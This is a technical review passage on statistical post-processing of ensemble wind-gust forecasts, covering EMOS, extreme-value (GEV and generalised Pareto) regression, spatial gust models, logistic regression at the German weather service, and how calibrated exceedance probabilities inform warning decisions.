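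These errors do not cancel. An event forecast to happen on 0.1% of days happens on 0.22% when the estimate is 8% too low and on 0.04% when it is 8% too high, which averages 0.13%. Gaetan, Giummole and Mameli warn that quantiles can have poor coverage when forecasters treat estimated coefficients as exact.

A semi-local fit is a compromise between regional and local fits that pools each station with similar ones. Lerch and Baran (2015), in *Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models*, compared all three for wind speed at 1,738 stations in Europe and North Africa, with 80 days of training data. The CRPS was 1.058 m/s for the raw ensemble, 0.957 for the regional fit and 0.790 for the local fit. The local fit failed numerically in about 0.1% of cases, where they used earlier estimates instead.

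The best semi-local fit, which pooled each station with the two others that had the most similar wind climate and forecast errors, scored 0.766. Pooling with the two nearest stations gave a worse score of 0.873, so distance was a poor measure of similarity. Lerch and Baran chose the number of stations using the same months on which they reported the scores, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but many other settings also beat the local fit.

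Improving the CRPS did not make the tails reliable. Intervals that should have contained 96.2% of observations contained 90.3% with the regional fit, 88.7% with the local fit and 89.9% with the best semi-local fit, so each left out more than twice as many observations as it should have.

Weather services also differ in how they pool data across sites. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* that the Met Office's system fits one wind-speed EMOS model to all its sites. For their own tests at 124 British stations, they divided the stations into four groups, roughly separating coastal from inland sites and exposed from sheltered ones.

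### Bayesian model averaging and member-by-member correction

EMOS reduces the ensemble to a mean and a variance, which loses information when the members fall into two groups. For example, a squall line might hit a town in half the members, with gusts of 25 m/s, and miss it in the rest, with gusts of 15 m/s. A normal distribution centred on the mean of 20 m/s would then peak at a speed that no member predicts.

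Bayesian model averaging preserves the separate groups of ensemble members. It places a distribution around each member's corrected forecast and averages these distributions, weighting each by its member's performance in the training period. Interchangeable members get equal weights. For wind, the individual distributions can be gamma or truncated normal. If each has a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the squall-line forecast gives a 7% chance of a gust between 18 and 22 m/s, compared with 29% from a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The method's probabilities for extremes can be unreliable, which Bishop and Shanley traced to centring the distributions on the members.

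Member-by-member correction changes the members themselves. A simple version replaces each member's forecast x with

a + b·m + r·(x − m)

where r stretches or shrinks the spread. To reach the EMOS standard deviation in the 21 m/s example, r must be 1.81, and a member with a gust of 24 m/s moves to 26.4 m/s. The members keep their order, so each remains a coherent weather scenario that can feed a flood or fire model. But with 50 members, the raw probability still can't take any value between 0 and 2%.

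Ylinen and Kilpinen (2018), in *Calibrating Ensemble Forecasts to Produce More Reliable Probabilistic Extreme Weather Forecasts*, fitted a distribution for European gusts, took evenly spaced quantiles from it, and assigned these to the ensemble members in their original order. The highest of 51 such quantiles lies near the 98th or 99th percentile, so the new members contain little information about rarer gusts.

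### Why ordinary days shape the far tail

EMOS coefficients minimise an average score, and nearly all of that score comes from ordinary weather. For the truncated normal at the German stations, thresholds above 15 m/s contribute 0.042 of the total CRPS of 1.045, or 4%. A large error in the far tail therefore barely affects the fit. No coefficient adjusts the tail alone, so once ordinary days have determined the location and variance, the chosen distribution family determines the rest of the distribution, including the tail.

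The table shows the chance of exceeding three thresholds for distributions that all have a mean of 20.95 m/s and a standard deviation of 2.72 m/s. The logistic distribution is symmetric like the normal but has heavier tails.

| Threshold | Truncated normal | Log-normal | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 6.8% | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| 30 m/s | 0.043% | 0.22% | 0.24% |
| 35 m/s | 0.00001% | 0.003% | 0.008% |

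At 25 m/s, a developer would need many forecasts to tell the families apart. Their probabilities differ by a factor of more than five at 30 m/s and several hundred at 35 m/s.

More data does not correct the misfit caused by choosing the wrong distribution family. In *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) fitted normal distributions to observations simulated from a logistic distribution, and the misfit remained even with 50,000 cases. When the family was correct, likelihood and CRPS fits converged to the same estimates, so a disagreement between them is a useful warning that the family is wrong.

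They found this disagreement in real temperature forecasts for an Alpine station. With a normal distribution, the likelihood fit was too wide in the middle, while the CRPS fit was sharper but left too many observations in the tails. Both problems largely disappeared with Student's t distribution, which has an extra parameter for the weight of its tails. Across 11 stations and many lead times, Student's t had a better logarithmic score than the normal in 97% of the likelihood fits. But for forecasts 18 hours ahead, its tails were too heavy, and the logistic distribution was better calibrated.

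Another option is to change the score used to fit the model. Wessel and colleagues gave high thresholds more weight, which improved forecasts of extreme winds but worsened those of ordinary winds.

Ylinen and Kilpinen modelled gusts with the Box-Cox t distribution, whose four parameters control its centre, spread, skewness and tail weight. They fitted one set of coefficients for all of Europe to the previous 30 days of data. The method improved forecasts of gusts above 15 m/s up to ten days ahead. However, it used the same tail-weight parameter at every station, and a test at 15 m/s provides little evidence of whether that parameter was right for gusts of 30 m/s.

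## Extreme-value distributions for peak gusts and other maxima

Ordinary days provide little evidence about which distribution family fits the far tail. A peak gust is the largest wind speed in a period, so extreme-value theory, the branch of probability concerned with the largest of many values, gives a reason to prefer a particular family for gusts.

### The highest of many wind speeds

An hour contains 1,200 non-overlapping 3-second intervals. Suppose the wind speeds in n such intervals are independent, and each exceeds a high speed y with probability e^(−y/σ). The highest of them is at most y only if all n are, which has probability

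(1 − e^(−y/σ))ⁿ ≈ exp(−n·e^(−y/σ)) = exp(−e^(−(y − μ)/σ)), where μ = σ·log n

The last expression is the Gumbel distribution. Doubling the length of the period moves it up by 0.69σ but leaves its width unchanged.

Wind speeds with other kinds of tail can lead to other distributions, but these all belong to one family. If the maximum of n independent values, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles down to a limiting distribution as n grows, that limit is a generalised extreme value distribution, or GEV (unless it is a single point):

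F(y) = exp(−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

This holds wherever the term in square brackets is positive. The location μ shifts the distribution, the scale σ stretches it, and the shape ξ determines its tail. The result plays the same role for maxima as the central limit theorem does for averages.

With ξ = 0 the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, which has an exponential tail. Far into the tail, raising the threshold by 2.3σ makes an exceedance ten times less likely. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail that falls like y^(−1/ξ). A negative ξ gives a tail that ends at μ − σ/ξ, so gusts above that speed have probability zero.

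For the 21 m/s ensemble forecast, EMOS gave a mean of 20.95 m/s and a standard deviation of 2.72 m/s. The table keeps these two numbers and changes only the distribution.

| Distribution | Above 25 m/s | Above 30 m/s | Above 35 m/s | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.8% | 0.04% | 0.00001% | none |
| GEV, ξ = −0.2 | 7.8% | 0.05% | 0 | 32.8 m/s |
| GEV, ξ = −0.1 | 8.1% | 0.37% | 0.004% | 43.6 m/s |
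| Gumbel, ξ = 0 | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.07% | none |
| GEV, ξ = 0.1 | 7.5% | 1.1% | 0.23% | none |

Replacing the normal distribution with the Gumbel hardly changes the probability of exceeding 25 m/s, but it raises the probability of exceeding 30 m/s about 18-fold, from once in 2,300 such forecasts to once in 130. Within the GEV family, the probability of exceeding 30 m/s also varies by a factor of more than 20 between shape parameters of ξ = −0.2 and ξ = 0.1. The probability of exceeding 25 m/s stays close to 8% over the same range, so a developer could not find the right shape by checking forecasts at 25 m/s.

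### Making the parameters depend on the forecast

GEV regression works like EMOS. The developer writes the location and scale as functions of predictors x₁, x₂ and so on, and keeps the shape constant:

μ = μ₀ + μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …

log σ = σ₀ + σ₁x₁ + σ₂x₂ + …

The logarithm keeps the scale positive, but some developers model σ directly. With the ensemble mean m as the only predictor, for example, the formulas might be μ = −0.22 + 0.95m and σ = 0.44 + 0.08m. If ξ = 0, a forecast of 21 m/s gives the Gumbel distribution in the table, with μ = 19.73 and σ = 2.12. A forecast of 28 m/s gives μ = 26.38 and σ = 2.68, and the chance of exceeding 30 m/s rises to 23%.

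In this example the scale depends on the ensemble mean, not the ensemble spread. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir arrived at the same form for German wind speeds. Their selection procedure put the probability that the ensemble variance belonged in either formula below 0.1%. Baran and colleagues tried three versions with a scale based on the spread, and all did worse than the one based on the mean. The drawback of using the mean is that two forecasts with the same mean get the same distribution, even if the members are close together in one and far apart in the other.

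Other weather variables can also help. In *Improving Predictions of Convective Storm Wind Gusts through Statistical Post-Processing*, Leclerc, Koch and colleagues (2025) fitted GEV distributions to hourly gusts in five Swiss regions, using output from the neural-network weather model Pangu-Weather. In their additive regression, the location rose with the wind at 10 metres and the scale rose with the wind at the 850 hPa level. The link with scale makes physical sense, because fast air aloft may or may not reach the ground.

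### Peak winds at a Dutch station

*Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir, 2012) contains the most detailed test of GEV regression for gusts. The test used 3,104 daily peak gusts recorded at Valkenburg in the Netherlands between January 2001 and July 2009. The candidate predictors were the day's mean wind, the variance of its hourly winds, the mean and maximum rain rate, pressure and pressure trend.

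All of these were observations from the same station on the same day, so the results are nowcasts, which estimate the gust from other current measurements. A real forecast would be less accurate. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir suggest replacing the observations with weather-model output, but did not test this.

To fit the coefficients by minimising the CRPS, they derived a formula for the score of a GEV with ξ ≠ 0:

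CRPS = [μ − y − σ/ξ]·[1 − 2F(y)] − (σ/ξ)·[2^ξ Γ(1 − ξ) − 2Γₗ(1 − ξ, −log F(y))]

Here y is the observed gust, Γ is the gamma function and Γₗ is the lower incomplete gamma function. This formula lets a computer score thousands of forecasts at every step of the fit without simulating gusts from each one.

The comparison method, which is standard in engineering, assumes that the ratio of the gust to the mean wind, minus 1, is log-normal. This method uses the mean wind even when the regression has no predictors. The table gives the CRPS in m/s for years left out of the fit.

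| Predictors | GEV (CRPS fit) | Log-normal gust factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.37 |
| Mean wind | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| + wind variance | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| + maximum rain rate | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| + pressure and its trend | 0.79 | 0.90 |

With the mean wind as the only predictor, the two methods perform almost equally well. The GEV improves more with the additional predictors, possibly because they also change its scale, whereas in the log-normal regression they change only the mean of the logarithm. For gusts above 25 m/s, the Brier score was 0.0039 for the GEV and 0.0066 for the log-normal, with a standard error of about 0.0009.

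The GEV forecasts were well calibrated except for the largest 1% of residuals, where the observed gusts were higher than the fitted distributions implied. These misses all occurred on days with a light or moderate mean wind. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir consider them fairly unimportant because strong gusts are very unlikely on such days. That is more reassuring for winter storms than for thunderstorms, which can produce a damaging gust on an otherwise calm day.

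The shape parameter was the least stable part of the fit. Its estimates varied widely across nine fits, each leaving out a different year. Real differences between the years would have moved the likelihood and CRPS estimates together, but the two were uncorrelated, which suggests that the variation was mostly estimation error.

The CRPS estimates had larger standard errors, because this score depends only weakly on the tail. If a gust of 30 m/s followed the 21 m/s forecast, the CRPS would be 7.5 m/s for the normal distribution and 7.6 m/s for the Gumbel, although the Gumbel gave gusts above 30 m/s a probability 18 times as high. The logarithmic score would be 7.5 for the normal and 5.6 for the Gumbel.

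A third, Bayesian fit averages the GEV distributions over all plausible parameter values, so its probabilities include the uncertainty about the shape. Its shape estimates changed little from year to year, and its overall scores were about as good as those of the other two fits. It scored slightly worse than the CRPS fit above 25 m/s, but the difference was much smaller than the standard error.

At Valkenburg, a GEV with only a seasonal cycle had a shape of −0.022, with a standard error of 0.014, so it was nearly a Gumbel. After the weather predictors were added, most shape estimates were clearly negative. Both results can be correct, because the climatological distribution mixes calm and stormy days, which lengthens its tail. A developer therefore cannot simply take the shape from a study of the station's long-term extremes.

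### Removing negative wind speeds

A GEV can give negative wind speeds a positive probability. For the German forecasts in the study by Baran and colleagues, this probability averaged only 0.01%. In their global data it averaged about 2.5%, and in the worst 1% of forecasts it was about 28% or more. They corrected this by truncating the distribution at zero:

F₀(y) = [F(y) − F(0)] / [1 − F(0)], for y ≥ 0

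The truncation also raises the upper tail, because it divides every exceedance probability by 1 − F(0). If 30% of the original distribution lies below zero, all exceedance probabilities rise by 43%. For a forecast of strong winds, F(0) is practically zero, so the truncation has almost no effect.

Truncating the GEV made little difference to the scores. On the German data, the truncated GEV had a CRPS of 1.031 m/s, compared with 1.034 for the ordinary GEV and 1.045 for the truncated normal. The part of the score above 15 m/s was 0.041 for both GEV versions and 0.042 for the truncated normal. On the global data, the ordinary GEV had the best CRPS, even though it gave some probability to negative wind speeds, and the truncated GEV came second. Baran and colleagues still recommend the truncated GEV, because a weather service could hardly issue a forecast with a 30% chance of a negative wind speed.

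### Excesses over a threshold

Keeping only the maximum of each period discards other high values, and some quantities, such as the temperature at noon, are not maxima at all. A related result covers these cases. Where maxima approach a GEV, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, or GPD, with the same shape:

H(y) = 1 − [1 + ξ(y − u)/σᵤ]^(−1/ξ), for y > u

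Here σᵤ is the scale of the excesses. The distribution is exponential when ξ = 0 and has an upper limit of u − σᵤ/ξ when ξ is negative.

The GPD describes only what happens above u, so a complete forecast needs another distribution for ordinary values. One solution is to keep the EMOS distribution up to u and attach a GPD above it. If the EMOS distribution gives a probability pᵤ of exceeding u, then for a higher speed y

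P(Y > y) = pᵤ · [1 + ξ(y − u)/σᵤ]^(−1/ξ)

For the 21 m/s forecast, suppose the normal distribution applies up to 25 m/s, so that pᵤ = 6.8%. Setting σᵤ = 1.41 m/s avoids a jump in the probability density at 25 m/s. The chance of exceeding 30 m/s is then 0.08% with ξ = −0.1, 0.19% with ξ = 0 and 0.32% with ξ = 0.1. The probability of exceeding 25 m/s is the same in each case, so the developer can adjust the tail without making the forecasts for ordinary days worse.

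The GPD describes the size of an excess once one has occurred, and pᵤ, which is estimated from all days, gives the chance that one occurs. Fitting the GPD only to exceedances therefore does not cause the error that comes from training only on storms.

Other methods combine the body and tail of a distribution more smoothly. The adaptive mixture in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) uses the forecast wind speed to determine whether a heavier-tailed distribution is needed. Some machine-learning methods attach a fitted tail to a forest of decision trees.

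The threshold has to be high enough for the GPD to be a good approximation and low enough to leave sufficient data. If excesses over u follow a GPD, so do excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σᵤ + ξ(v − u). Developers can therefore estimate ξ for a series of rising thresholds and choose the lowest one above which the estimates stay roughly constant. However, the estimates become noisier as the threshold rises, which can make a real trend difficult to distinguish from noise.

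With n independent excesses, the standard error of a likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. With a station's 98th percentile as the threshold, 15 years of daily peak gusts give about 110 excesses and a standard error of about 0.1. If the estimate is zero, values from −0.2 to 0.2 are plausible, and the chance of exceeding 30 m/s in the example could be from 0.014% to 0.46%. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile would give five times as many excesses and more than halve the standard error, but many of the added gusts would be ordinary. Several excesses from one storm also provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

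### Does a negative shape mean that gusts have a limit?

The estimated shape parameter ξ is often negative for gusts. Ertz and Friederichs (2025), in *Post-processing of wind gusts from COSMO-REA6*, fitted a separate GEV regression at each of 109 German stations. The 95% interval for ξ lay entirely below zero at 84 of them, and ξ was clearly positive at only one.

Taken literally, these fits imply an upper limit on gust speed at each station, which may be only slightly above the existing record. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) gives an example of the danger from a forecast of a different climate extreme. The fitted GEV had an upper limit of 0.9143 m, and the value that then occurred was 0.916 m. Under the logarithmic score, one such event gives an infinite penalty.

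A negative shape estimate can arise even where no upper limit exists, because the theory is exact only for infinitely long periods. For the maximum of 1,200 independent normal values, the best-fitting GEV has a shape of about −0.08, although a normal distribution has no upper limit. This GEV is accurate for typical maxima but wrong far above them. Longer periods reduce the error very slowly and leave fewer maxima to fit. *From Winter Storm Thermodynamics to Wind Gust Extremes* (2025) tested several definitions and settled on the daily maximum over all grid points in a region.

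Ertz and Friederichs set ξ = 0 at every station because they did not want to rule out any gust. They conclude that the data justify this choice or at least do not contradict it, which is hard to reconcile with the 84 intervals that exclude zero. The choice makes more sense as a precaution, since it probably overstates the chance of very high gusts but never gives one zero probability. In the table for the 21 m/s forecast, changing ξ from −0.1 to 0 doubles the chance of exceeding 30 m/s. The blended GEV is a compromise that avoids the hard upper limit, and it gave the 0.916 m event a positive probability.

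Standard tests of fit are of limited use for extreme gusts. Leclerc and colleagues checked the GEV with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed distribution functions. The test did not reject the GEV for hourly gusts at Geneva, Lugano or Zurich. But the diagnostic plots for these stations cover only three weeks, or about 500 hours, which is too short to check the probability of a gust expected once in several thousand hours. The test is also insensitive to the tails, where both functions are close to 0 or 1.

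### Forecast errors are not maxima

A more basic limit is that the theoretical argument applies to the highest wind speed when the weather is known. A forecast also has errors in the weather itself, and extreme-value theory does not imply that those errors follow a GEV.

Suppose that the peak gust would have a Gumbel distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s if the weather were known, and that uncertainty in the forecast weather adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2.27 m/s. The total standard deviation is 2.72 m/s, as before. The chance of exceeding 30 m/s is now 0.16%, compared with 0.8% if the whole uncertainty were Gumbel and 0.04% if it were all normal. The weather error becomes more dominant at longer lead times, which weakens the case for a GEV.

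The evidence is consistent with this but hardly conclusive. The GEV did very well at Valkenburg, where the predictors were observations. In the longer-range global forecasts of Baran and colleagues, the truncated normal did better for high winds, though the thresholds were too low to tell us much about damaging gusts.

### Gusts at places without stations

Warnings cover whole countries, but gust measurements come from scattered stations. Ertz and Friederichs built a model that applies relationships estimated at the stations to the places between them.

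One study used a Gumbel distribution for the daily peak gust between 13:00 and 18:00 UTC, from May to October. Following earlier work, it modelled the difference between the gust and the mean wind, which gave better results than modelling the gust directly. The location parameter depends on the maximum wind, the mean wind and the height difference between the station and its grid cell. The logarithm of the scale parameter depends on the maximum and mean wind.

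In the simplest version, all stations share the same coefficients. In the spatial version, the intercept of the location formula and its coefficient for the mean wind vary across Germany as Gaussian random fields, so nearby places tend to have similar coefficients, and the similarity fades with distance at a rate estimated from the data. The model is a Bayesian hierarchical one. Its top level describes the gusts, the middle levels link the Gumbel parameters to the predictors and describe how the coefficients vary in space, and the lowest level contains the priors.

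In mountains, places close together can have very different wind climates, as the summit of the Brocken and the town of Braunlage do. The model therefore includes the height difference, multiplied by a factor, in the distance between stations. Before fitting, Ertz and Friederichs expected this factor to be around 100. With that value, two stations 10 km apart on the map and 700 m apart in height count as 71 km apart.

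For a place without a station, the model interpolates the coefficients from the surrounding stations by kriging. Far from any station, the coefficients return to the national average and become more uncertain. To test the interpolation, Ertz and Friederichs left out one station at a time, trained the model on the other stations in odd years between 2001 and 2018, and predicted the gusts at the missing station in even years.

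The version with shared coefficients typically improved on each station's own climatology by 10% to 45%. The spatial version improved the score for predicted quantiles by a further 2% to 5% at the median station, but the gain for the probabilities of exceeding 14 and 18 m/s was only about 2%. At 25 and 29 m/s the two versions were about equally good. The spatial version did better at 33 m/s, but neither had significant skill over climatology at that threshold. The data exclude the winter storms that cause most of the damage.

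The gain came from distinguishing windy from calm cases more clearly. Calibration was slightly worse for most quantiles, because interpolation pulls an unusual station towards its neighbours. At Frankfurt, the predicted distributions were too low on average and too wide, and these errors partly cancelled at the quantiles and thresholds tested. In the valley town of Garmisch-Partenkirchen, even a model trained on the station's own data was no better than climatology.

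Ertz and Friederichs also used the model to produce gridded fields of 121 by 161 cells over Germany. They make no claim about the fields' accuracy over the North Sea because they had no observations there to check them against.

The predictors come from a reanalysis, COSMO-REA6, rather than from forecasts. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by running one fixed version of a model and repeatedly correcting it with observations, which here include mean winds from weather stations but not gusts. A two-day forecast has larger errors, so its distribution would need a larger scale and more shrinkage towards climatology. Using the published coefficients with forecast winds would probably give distributions that are too narrow. The model structure can be kept, with the ensemble mean as a predictor, but the coefficients would have to be refitted.

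The model also treats gusts at different stations as independent once the predictors are known. This assumption affects probabilities for a region, though not for any single station. If each of ten stations has an 8% chance of a gust above 25 m/s, the chance that at least one records such a gust is 57% if the stations are independent and 8% if they always exceed the threshold together.

Friederichs, Wahl and Buschow (2018), in *Post-processing of spatial extremes*, post-processed gusts using five years of forecasts from the German regional ensemble. They first fitted a distribution at each station, conditional on the ensemble, and used it to put the gusts on a common scale. They then used a Brown–Resnick process, which extends extreme-value theory from single maxima to whole fields, to model how the remaining variation is related across stations. *Statistical Post-Processing of Forecasts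 for Extremes Using Bivariate Brown-Resnick Processes* (2013) had applied such a process to forecast and observed gusts jointly.

Friederichs and colleagues found that extremes at different places were more closely related in the weather model than in the observations. A forecast that kept these stronger relationships would therefore underestimate the chance of a severe gust somewhere in the region, even if its probabilities were correct at every station.

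## Direct regression for threshold probabilities in gust warnings

EMOS and GEV regression fit a whole distribution and then use its tail to calculate the probability of exceeding a threshold. A warning service needs these probabilities for only a few fixed gust speeds, so it can also estimate each one directly from past exceedances.

### Logistic regression for one event

For a single threshold, the developer codes each past case as 1 if the gust exceeded it and 0 if not. A straight line fitted to these zeros and ones can give probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by making the logarithm of the odds linear in the predictors:

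log(p/(1 − p)) = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of an exceedance, and the predictors x₁, x₂ and so on can be ensemble statistics such as the mean. Solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …)))

which always lies between 0 and 1.

Hess gives coefficients for gusts above 13.9 m/s in Germany, with a statistical forecast of the gust speed as the only predictor. One hour ahead, c₀ is −17.74 and c₁ is 1.30. A forecast of 12 m/s therefore gives log-odds of −2.14, or a probability of 10.5%, and each additional metre per second multiplies the odds by 3.7. Sixteen hours ahead, the coefficients are −12.51 and 0.92. The same 12 m/s forecast gives 19%, because forecast errors are larger and a gust is more likely to exceed the threshold when the forecast is below it. A forecast of 16 m/s gives 96% at one hour and 90% at sixteen.

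Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the coefficients that maximise a sum over past cases. Each case contributes log p if the exceedance happened and log(1 − p) if it did not, where p is the forecast probability. An exceedance lowers the sum by 2.3 if its forecast probability was 10% and by 4.6 if it was 1%.

The developer doesn't have to choose a distribution family for the gusts, but the fit doesn't account for how far each gust was from the threshold. At a threshold of 25 m/s, gusts of 26 and 40 m/s count the same, and a gust of 24.9 m/s counts the same as a calm day.

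The ensemble spread is also awkward to use. A larger spread should move probabilities towards 50%, but a spread term in the equation moves the log-odds in the same direction whatever the mean forecast. One remedy is to use the product of the mean and spread as a predictor.

### Extended logistic regression

Separate regressions for different thresholds can contradict each other. Suppose the log-odds are −16 + 0.8m for gusts above 20 m/s and −10 + 0.4m for gusts above 25 m/s, where m is the ensemble mean. The two equations are consistent when m is above 15 m/s. At m = 12 m/s, however, they give a 0.17% chance of exceeding 20 m/s and a 0.55% chance of exceeding 25 m/s, which implies a negative probability of a gust between 20 and 25 m/s.

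Extended logistic regression, which Daniel Wilks proposed in 2009, prevents this by making the threshold t a predictor in a single equation:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁m − α·g(t)

Because g never decreases and α is positive, raising the threshold never raises the probability of exceeding it. The extended regression also needs less data because it has fewer coefficients: with one weather predictor and eight thresholds, it has three, while separate regressions have 16 in total.

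However, a single equation for all thresholds defines a full predictive distribution. Messner, Mayr and colleagues (2013) point out in *Extending extended logistic regression for ensemble post-processing* that it assumes g(y) follows a logistic distribution with a constant width. With g(t) = t, β₀ = 0.667, β₁ = 0.633 and α = 0.667, the 21 m/s ensemble forecast gives a 6.3% chance of a gust above 25 m/s and a 0.24% chance of one above 30 m/s, the same probabilities as EMOS with a logistic distribution. The choice of g therefore reintroduces the assumption about the tail.

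Messner and colleagues made the width depend on the spread by dividing the right-hand side of the equation by an exponential function of the spread. They also tested ordered logistic regression, which estimates a separate intercept for each threshold but keeps the intercepts in order. This method doesn't require g, but it gives probabilities only at the thresholds used in the fit. The two methods performed similarly for wind speed and rain at Paris and Vienna, and the square root worked well as g. The highest threshold was only the 90th percentile of the local climate, so the test provides little evidence about damaging winds.

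### Ensemble-MOS at the German weather service

DWD built its Ensemble-MOS system to support warnings. It forecasts about 150 quantities observed at more than 320 stations in and around Germany, including fog, thunderstorms and the highest gust over periods of different lengths. The archive begins in December 2010. Candidate predictors include ensemble means, ensemble spreads and averages over neighbouring grid points.

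DWD applies the regression to ensemble statistics instead of correcting each member. Regression pulls forecasts towards climatology as they become less accurate, so correcting the members individually would leave them too close together when the uncertainty is largest.

The system calculates gust probabilities in two steps, which Hess and Reichert (2017) describe in *Postprocessing and Calibration of Wind-Gusts of the COSMO-DE-EPS Ensemble*. A local linear regression first forecasts the gust speed at each station. A logistic regression that pools all stations then converts this speed into a probability for each of eight warning levels, from 12.9 to 38.6 m/s.

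For the 13.9 m/s threshold, a forecast speed near 13.7 m/s gives a 50% probability at every lead time. Only the width of the curve changes, from a standard deviation of 1.40 m/s at one hour to 1.98 m/s at sixteen. Hess replaces the separate widths with a smooth function of lead time, which makes the forecasts more consistent from hour to hour. Each warning level still has its own fit, so the equations don't prevent contradictions between levels.

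The stepwise selection includes the ensemble spread less often than one might expect. Hess explains that the spread is often too small and too steady to indicate the current error. Gust errors also tend to vary with the forecast speed, so the ensemble mean already contains some of the same information.

The published reliability check covers gusts above 7.7 m/s at 18 stations in the calmer north German plain, from May to July 2016. For forecasts six hours ahead, the Ensemble-MOS probabilities were well calibrated, while the raw ensemble predicted such gusts far too often. This supports pooling for ordinary winds, but 7.7 m/s is well below the lowest warning level.

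The shape of the curve matters most at calm stations, where nearly every forecast is far below the severe levels. For a forecast of 7 m/s, the logistic curve with the one-hour coefficients gives a 0.018% chance of exceeding 13.9 m/s, while a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives 0.0001%. Hess found that observations after forecasts of 21 to 25 m/s were close to normally distributed, so the logistic curve may overstate such small probabilities.

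In 2020 the system was running in trial mode. DWD has since applied the same regression approach to its newer ensemble, ICON-D2-EPS, for heavy rain. *Radar Maxima* (Hess, 2025) reports that the rain product recently switched to a neural network, with similar results. *Modernization of the seamless point-based forecasting system MOSMIX using AI* (Schröder, Brune and Trepte, 2026) describes a planned neural-network successor to a related regression system that DWD has used for decades. The successor's gust forecasts are so far about as accurate as the old system's.

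Automated gust warnings are also still at the research stage. *First Results and Evaluation of Automated Wind Gust Warnings* (Felsberg, Königer and colleagues, 2025) presents a DWD system that combines several ICON ensembles into maps of exceedance probabilities and assigns a warning level where the probability is high enough. *Automated Warnings* (Felsberg, Königer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the system was running continuously for gusts, frost and rain but was still a research prototype.

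### A comparison on simulated extremes

Williams, Ferro and Kwasniok (2015) compared four methods in *A comparison of ensemble post-processing methods for extreme events*, and logistic regression performed worst. The study first appeared in 2014, and Williams (2016) gives its details in *Statistical methods for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*.

The experiment used the Lorenz 1996 system, a small set of equations that imitates some features of the atmosphere. The simulated truth had eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. The forecast model produced 24-member ensembles and replaced the fast variables with a simple formula, which gave it realistic errors. Each method was fitted to 500 separate training samples and tested on 190,000 independent cases. This is far more data than any weather archive could provide for rare events.

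The extreme events were values of one slow variable below its 1st or 2nd percentile. The table gives Brier scores, multiplied by 100,000, for forecasts of the 1% event trained on 1,000 cases. Climatology scores 990. The lead times are in the model's own units, and the EMOS version uses a normal distribution.

| Method | Lead time 1 | Lead time 3 | Lead time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 198 | 566 | 987 |
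| Bayesian model averaging | 127 | 343 | 700 |
| Best-member dressing | 127 | 349 | 711 |
| EMOS | 127 | 342 | 707 |
| Logistic regression | 166 | 369 | 742 |

The first three post-processing methods performed almost equally well only when Williams and colleagues applied the same kind of bias correction to all of them. The correction used in the table is a linear function of the ensemble mean. With a constant correction, the EMOS score at lead time 5 was 959, barely better than climatology, and the probabilities of the extreme event were much too high because a constant correction cannot shrink an extreme forecast towards climatology. The linear correction largely removed this problem from Bayesian model averaging as well, so the choice of distribution mattered less than how its centre was corrected.

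Logistic regression probably did worse because it had few events to learn from. A sample of 1,000 cases contains about ten 1% events, and a sample of 100 contains about one. The other methods also learn from ordinary cases, and their scores depended much less on the sample size. Adding the ensemble variance as a predictor made logistic regression even worse, raising its score at lead time 1 from 166 to 214.

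The ranking may not carry over to a system like DWD's, which pools stations to collect far more events. With 15 or 25 years of real forecasts, Wilks and Hamill (2007, *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*) generally preferred logistic regression and EMOS for daily temperature and for temperature and rain one to two weeks ahead, but they did not test gusts. A normal distribution also suits the rare events in the Lorenz system fairly well. If the tail of real gusts has a different shape, a method that learns mostly from ordinary days has less of an advantage.

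### From a probability to a warning

The simplest model of a decision has a user who can pay a cost C for protection, which prevents a loss L if the event happens. Without protection the expected loss is pL, so the user should act when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

Suppose securing a crane costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20. The operator should secure it when the probability of a damaging gust exceeds 5%. Just above this threshold, about 19 of every 20 actions will be unnecessary, but acting is still cheaper on average.

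A miscalibrated probability can lead the operator to the wrong action. For the 21 m/s ensemble forecast, the raw normal curve gave a 0.4% chance of a gust above 25 m/s, and EMOS gave 6.8%. If 6.8% is correct, an operator who trusts the raw curve leaves the crane unsecured and loses an average of 136 units over 100 such days. Securing it each time would cost 100. If the operator instead relies on an overforecast of 8% when the true chance is 3%, they spend 100 units over 100 days to prevent an average loss of 60.

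A forecast error does not change this operator's decision if the forecast and correct probabilities are on the same side of 5%. Forecasting 20% instead of 60% leads to the same action, but it would mislead a user whose C/L is 30%. Probabilities issued to users with different costs therefore need to be calibrated at every level.

Small ensembles cause wrong decisions even without model error. With 50 members, the raw probability exceeds 5% only if at least three members forecast the event. If the true chance is 8% and the members are independent draws from the true distribution, fewer than three will forecast it in 23% of cases.

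If the raw probabilities were always wrong in the same way, the operator could compensate by acting at a different probability level, for example whenever the raw value exceeds 2%. This fails when the error varies with lead time, station or storm type.

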